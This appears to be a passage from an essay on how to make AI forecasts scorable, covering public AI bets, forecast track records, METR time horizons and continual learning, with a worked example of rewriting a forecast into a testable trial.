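Alexander clearly won the bet, but his win did not settle whether GPT-4o had the ability Vitor thought was missing. The model made mistakes on a longer prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, Marcus objected that publicly known examples are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train on them. This was a reasonable concern, since the prompts had been public for three years. Another reader tried some of Marcus's own examples and got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy, but the picture of a woman writing with her left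 hand and wearing a watch set to 3:20 had many errors. GPT-4o's skill evidently extended beyond the five prompts, but it had gaps. Vitor and Alexander could have avoided some of this doubt by giving the prompts to Gwern in a sealed envelope.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which would not help a clairvoyant much. He therefore added five tasks, adapted from a list he had written with Davis, and predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

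- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win the bet if AI could do at least three of the tasks. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported that others had raised the stake fivefold and that Musk had not answered.

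The list is much better than the definition, but several of its words would have caused disputes. Testing can rarely show that a long program has no bugs left. A strict reader could also say that a system that fails to convert even one proof can't convert "arbitrary" proofs. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. He called this a clarification, and it fits a bet about general intelligence, but it also made the challenge harder two years after he had published it. An opponent with $500,000 at stake would probably have contested the change.

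### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. They kept four from the offer to Musk and dropped cooking, because they did not want the bet to depend on robots. The film task now includes knowing when to laugh. The new tasks are to:

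- write obituaries of the quality found in The New York Times, without inventions;
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
- write "Pulitzer-caliber books";
- write "Oscar-caliber screenplays";
- make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".

The last three must involve little or no human help.

If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, the terms favour Brundage only when

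2,000p > 20,000(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 91 per cent. The odds therefore show how confident Brundage was. They reveal little about Marcus, who could have accepted them even if he thought AI would probably succeed.

Early forecasts show how much the terms matter. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. A related question on the site put the chance that AI would accomplish more than two of "Gary Marcus' proposed AI achievements" before 2030 at 96 per cent. Forecasters expected Marcus to beat Brundage but would have expected him to lose to Musk on the original terms. These forecasts are compatible because the bet with Brundage ends two years earlier and includes three prize-level tasks, at least one of which AI must do for Brundage to win, even if it does the other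 seven.

To avoid relying on tests that nobody runs, the two men count a task if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. They suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is fair to Brundage, since people may not attempt a task that has no commercial use. But even a clairvoyant who sees every event could not settle the bet without also knowing what would have happened in an attempt that nobody made. A panel with "broad discretion" decides such questions, and may take months to do so.

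They also had to change the proof task after Litt, the Toronto mathematician, raised concerns about it. The program must now correctly convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in computer-readable libraries or that the program can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. They had not yet set the page limit.

As of December 2026, the bet has a little over a year to run. AI has come much closer on several tasks. Claude has translated its own proof that VP ≠ VNP into Lean, and GPT-6 Astra has learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people need. Prize-level writing looks further away, and in August Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor. Brundage's best chance may therefore be the task about discoveries. Even someone who knew everything about Claude's proof might not know whether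 to call it "Nobel-caliber", partly because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The judges may have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much guidance is "little".

### Easy to mark or hard to dismiss

A prize-level book would be harder to dismiss than a high test score, but also harder to judge, because people would argue about whether a given book reached that level. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post shows how this problem affects even a careful forecaster. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five within the year and about a 20 per cent chance for each of the others. In August she scored them with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

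The forecast about solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad was the easiest to mark, since several systems had earned full marks. She knew of no documented case of AI organising a child's birthday party with about 20 guests. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone publishing it, and Sol thought it probably hadn't. She had also given AI a 20 per cent chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by the time she marked it, but several people told her that AI could not explain its research well enough to write the paper. She called the forecast "beaten in spirit". The Metaculus question about weakly general AI may be similar, because its unmet conditions now have little to do with how capable AI is.

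Cotra also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on a task when a program can mark the results. A list of easily marked tasks will then make AI's progress look faster than it is at work in general. Cotra judged that AI had surpassed her expectations in mathematics, but in the same month she thought it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

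### Forecasts of scores, revenue and task length

Some forecasters predict numbers instead of using ability words. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of results. The forecasters included Todd himself, AI experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

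| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
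| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. He had estimated a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027.

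Avoiding ability words did not make these forecasters accurate, but it did make their errors measurable, so Todd could work out what he had done wrong. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. A forecaster who says that AI lacks understanding cannot measure how wrong he was.

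Todd's scoring is itself biased towards forecasts that AI beat, because in October 2026 he could already count the end-of-year forecasts it had passed but not those it would fail to reach. The gap on FrontierMath is far too large for this bias to explain. The same models also produced most of the results, so his examples are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Forecasters did well on some questions. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against a result of 40.7. But the forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 points too low.

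The forecast about task length uses a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and how often a model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

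Forecasters like this measure because it has no fixed maximum and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model can reason. A clairvoyant could say whether METR will publish an 80 per cent horizon above six hours before 2027. But a six-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person six hours. Most of the tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would do at something like planning a wedding. The estimates also become uncertain as models approach the longest tasks in the set, and METR has had to add harder ones. Like the Loebner Prize, the measure depends on somebody continuing to maintain it.

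### Which forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are a biased sample for judging optimists or sceptics. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation is still a standard example of early hype, but Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying it. He also found that the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong and exaggerated the abilities of a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor.

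Cautious forecasts from the same period get less attention. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners before machines could think alone, and he wrote that this stage "may be 10 or 500" years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than 50 years.

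Sceptics' wrong forecasts also get more attention than their correct ones. Bar-Hillel's "never" is famous partly because it was wrong. In his letter to Musk, Marcus also guaranteed that Tesla would not ship level-five cars in 2022 or 2023. He was right, but hardly anyone mentions it. Optimists' correct forecasts are overlooked too. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025, a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

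Forecasting sites reduce this bias by recording every forecast, and Brooks does so by scoring his whole list each January. But Metaculus does not score forecasts on questions it resolves as "Ambiguous". Vague questions are more likely to be resolved this way, so even a complete record provides little evidence of how well people forecast AI's common sense or understanding.

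## Continual learning: rewriting an open forecast so that it can be scored

In 2025 and 2026 many people said the main thing AI lacked was *continual learning*, the ability to learn from experience and keep what it learns, as a new employee does over the first few months. Most forecasts about it are not due yet, so forecasters can still revise the wording before anyone knows the result.

### Patel's saxophone

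The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) started much of this discussion with an essay that June. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated them five out of ten and complained that they did not keep improving, as his human editors did. A model could pick up his taste partway through an essay, after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost this when the session ended.

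A model can write a summary of each session to read in the next one. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next beginner a page of notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play. He had also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

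The saxophone is a biased example, because playing one is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, while a client's preferences may fit on a page. The Claude Code example is better evidence, because programming is mostly text and the notes still failed.

Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and on 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". He also thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped that day, but nobody can score that claim because progress did not stop.

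Patel (2025) took a stricter position in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that either models would soon learn on the job in a self-directed way or AGI was "not imminent". According to the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he also expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

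### Karpathy and Sutton

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar diagnosis in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared a model's *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, to working memory, and what it learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. He said people seem to transfer the day's experience to long-term memory while they sleep, and language models have no such process. He expected agents that could work like an employee or an intern to take about a decade to build, and continual learning was only one of the things he thought they lacked. When Patel asked why a decade, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

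*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the same gap between training and context but suggests that researchers may soon close it. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or *weights*, and changing them to store something new tends to overwrite what it learned before.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award laureate and a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), goes further. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argued that nobody can teach a system everything in advance, because every workplace has its own people and quirks. He said a system has to learn these during normal work, and the lessons should go into its weights. He considers language models the wrong place to start.

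In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interviewer asked Sutton whether chatbots that remember their users are continual learners. "Their weights never change," he replied. To counter forgetting, he gives each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He also keeps adding randomly set units to the network to try them out. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this way from scratch, because the method also involves learning how to learn. Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within a couple of years.

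### Long contexts, notes and retraining

Critics of the argument for waiting reject different premises. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing on his site Interconnects, rejected the premise that present methods will not produce continual learning. He expected scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, doubted that continual learning was necessary, and thought language models would have a transformational impact even if they never gained it.

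*Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* argues that a long context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. An agent keeps notes on its work, and the newer model that replaces it inherits and improves them. The post predicted that this approach would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in a comment on Patel's June essay that developers might train a model further every week, and eventually every day, on data from its work. He put the chance of humanlike learning by the end of 2028 at 50%, mainly because he expected AI to speed up AI research by then.

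Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also replied to Patel. He thought models differed from people only in degree, in that they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could match the best people at learning on the job. If he is right, AI can bring about one of the most important outcomes without first gaining that ability.

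### Where the forecasts stand

In early 2026, AI companies and their critics disagreed widely about how hard continual learning was. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called it "not as difficult as it seems" and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution that year.

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel: even odds on the taxes by 2028 and on learning any white-collar job by 2032 | Open |
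| Patel: companies will release something they call continual learning in 2026 | Roughly true; Anthropic sells memory for agents, and a customer calls it "continuous learning" |
| Karpathy: about a decade until agents can work like employees | Open until about 2035 |
| Douglas: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | A few weeks left, and no agreed test of "satisfying" |
| Kokotajlo: even odds by the end of 2028 | Open |
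| *Prosaic Continual Learning*: memory becomes quite useful over 2026 and 2027 | Businesses report benefits, but the forecast has no pass mark |

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that memory helped the retailer Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97 per cent. Another customer, Wisedocs, checked documents 30 per cent faster. These figures come from a product announcement, so they are weak evidence of how much the agents learned.

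Results from a controlled test are less flattering. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent gets a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries. The database's organisation changes halfway through, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

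Each system does the tasks twice, once keeping its experience and once starting fresh every time. The score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (r<sub>experienced</sub> − r<sub>fresh</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>fresh</sub>)

Here r is the average reward and r<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible. A system that earns 40 out of 100 when fresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent. Comparing the same system with and without experience matters because a more capable model may earn more without learning anything.

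Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the largest gain, 25.4 per cent, with the full record of its earlier work in its context. It gained 18.2 per cent when it kept notes instead, which supports Patel's complaint about summaries. But the better result came without any change to the weights. Models commonly held on to early mistakes. Parth Asawa says in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that they struggled to revise their beliefs about the database even after being told of the change.

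Asawa also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable, managing its own memory, later outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet. Note-keeping is therefore improving, but it is hard to tell by how much. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only models from the spring or earlier. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, was still working on human scores for some tasks, so nobody can yet compare a gain of 25 per cent with a person's.

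In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel repeated that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to rely on notes passed from session to session.

### A definition and some hard cases

Asawa defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning that's stable over long horizons". "Sample-efficient" means that the system learns from few examples, and "online" means that it learns while it works. For a forecast about jobs, judges can turn this into four conditions. A system learns on the job if, after some months in one workplace:

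1. it does new tasks there better than a copy of the same system without that experience;
2. the improvement lasts from one session to the next and does not damage its other skills;
3. it adjusts when the workplace changes;
4. it needs no more practice or help than a competent person new to the same job.

| Case | Does the system learn on the job? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot remembers that a customer is vegetarian | Not on this evidence. Memory stores a fact, which may or may not improve later work. |
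| A model picks up an editor's style during a session and loses it afterwards | No. This is in-context learning, and it does not last. |
| An agent keeps notes and does new tasks better months later | Yes, if it also meets the other conditions. |
| A context window holds six months of work | Yes, on the same terms. |
| A developer retrains a model on data from all its customers | Only if one workplace's lessons improve the model's work there without extra help from engineers. |
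| A company replaces its model with a more capable one | No. A fresh copy of the new model would be just as good. |

Sutton would reject the agent that keeps notes, because its weights do not change. His criterion is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how well a system learns. If notes can't contain what a worker needs to know, an agent that relies on them will fail the four conditions anyway. A forecaster who cares whether the weights change, regardless of how well the system learns, should say so in the forecast.

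The retraining case is harder. Javed accepts that the coding company Cursor practises a form of continual learning when it updates a model with data from many users, but he objects that one user cannot teach the model something specific without competing with all the others. The definition therefore requires improvement in a particular workplace.

### Two routes to the outcome

Let A mean that the ability arrives in time, and X that the outcome happens by the deadline. Then

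P(X) = P(A) · P(X given A) + P(not A) · P(X given not A)

A strict pegged forecast sets the last factor to zero, because under it the outcome cannot happen without the ability. Suppose a strict forecaster gives the ability a 20 per cent chance of arriving, and the outcome a 70 per cent chance if it does. Her forecast for the outcome is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A second forecaster agrees with both numbers but gives the outcome a 30 per cent chance if the ability does not arrive. His forecast is 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

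| | Strict forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for X | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Brier score if X happens | 0.86² ≈ 0.74 | 0.62² ≈ 0.38 |
| Brier score if X does not happen | 0.14² ≈ 0.02 | 0.38² ≈ 0.14 |

Lower scores are better, so the strict forecaster wins by about 0.12 if X does not happen and loses by about 0.36 if it does. Her expected score is better only if the true chance of X is below 26 per cent, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

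These scores do not show who was right about the ability. X might happen because the ability arrived, which both forecasters allowed for. Judges therefore need to record A as well:

| Result | Strict forecaster's probability | Second forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and outcome | 14% | 14% |
| Ability without outcome | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome without ability | 0% | 24% |
| Neither | 80% | 56% |

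The strict view would be wrong only if the outcome arrived without the ability. If neither arrives, that mildly supports the strict view, because she thought this result more likely than he did.

Patel's dates imply that he does not hold the strict view about taxes. Suppose that in June 2025 he gave humanlike learning a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Even if such learning guaranteed that AI could do the taxes, it would account for only 20 of the 50 percentage points he gave that outcome. The other 30 would have to come from the 80 per cent of cases without such learning, so P(X given not A) would be at least 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. His December statement about AGI is much closer to a strict forecast.

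### Rewriting the forecast

The forecast "AI won't do a whole office job until it can learn on the job" fails the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant could not judge it without knowing which job is meant, how well AI must do it and what counts as learning. Judges could score a forecast built on Patel's example of a video editor who gets to know a show over six months.

1. *Choose an outcome that does not mention the ability.* Thirty podcasts each try out an AI system and an experienced human editor who is new to the show. Both edit the same recordings for six months, with the same briefing and feedback. In the last month, producers compare unlabelled edits. X happens if they prefer the AI's edit at least half the time. A system could win by learning the job or by being very good from the first day.

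2. *Write an observable test of the ability.* Producers give the judges sealed lists of their preferences, such as cutting long pauses but keeping laughter, and change a few of them in the fourth month. In the sixth month, the judges restart the AI from whatever it has saved and count how many current preferences its edits follow. They compare it with a fresh copy that has the original briefing and the show's published episodes, and compare the human editor with an equally experienced newcomer. A happens if the AI's gain is at least as large as the human's and it still does as well as the fresh copy on a set of ordinary editing tasks. If the AI scores 80 and its fresh copy 50, its gain is 30/50, or 60 per cent. If the human scores 85 and the newcomer 45, the human's gain is 40/55, or 73 per cent, and the AI fails.

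3. *Fix the date.* The trial runs once, from June to November 2030, with the best system that the public can buy in May. The judges publish both results by 31 December.

4. *Name the judge.* Each side picks one judge, and those two pick a third. The sides pay for the trial in advance, so that the question does not stay open because nobody ran the test.

5. *Decide what to do if the test breaks.* The judges repeat the trial once, with new podcasts and the same pass marks, if the AI had access to the sealed lists, if a person did some of its work, or if fewer than 20 podcasts finish. If the repeat fails too, they void the forecast. If the fresh copy already follows more than 90 per cent of the preferences, there is too little left to learn, so they void the ability test but keep the outcome. Using notes is not a fault, and neither is a result that somebody finds unconvincing.

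6. *Give separate probabilities.* Each forecaster publishes P(A), P(X given A) and P(X given not A) before the trial. With the second forecaster's numbers, these are 20, 70 and 30 per cent, which makes 38 per cent for X. Someone who believes that AI can't do the job without learning on it should put the last number at or near zero.

The trial would be expensive and would cover only one job. Patel's forecast for 2032 is about any white-collar work, so testing it would require comparable trials in a random sample of white-collar jobs.
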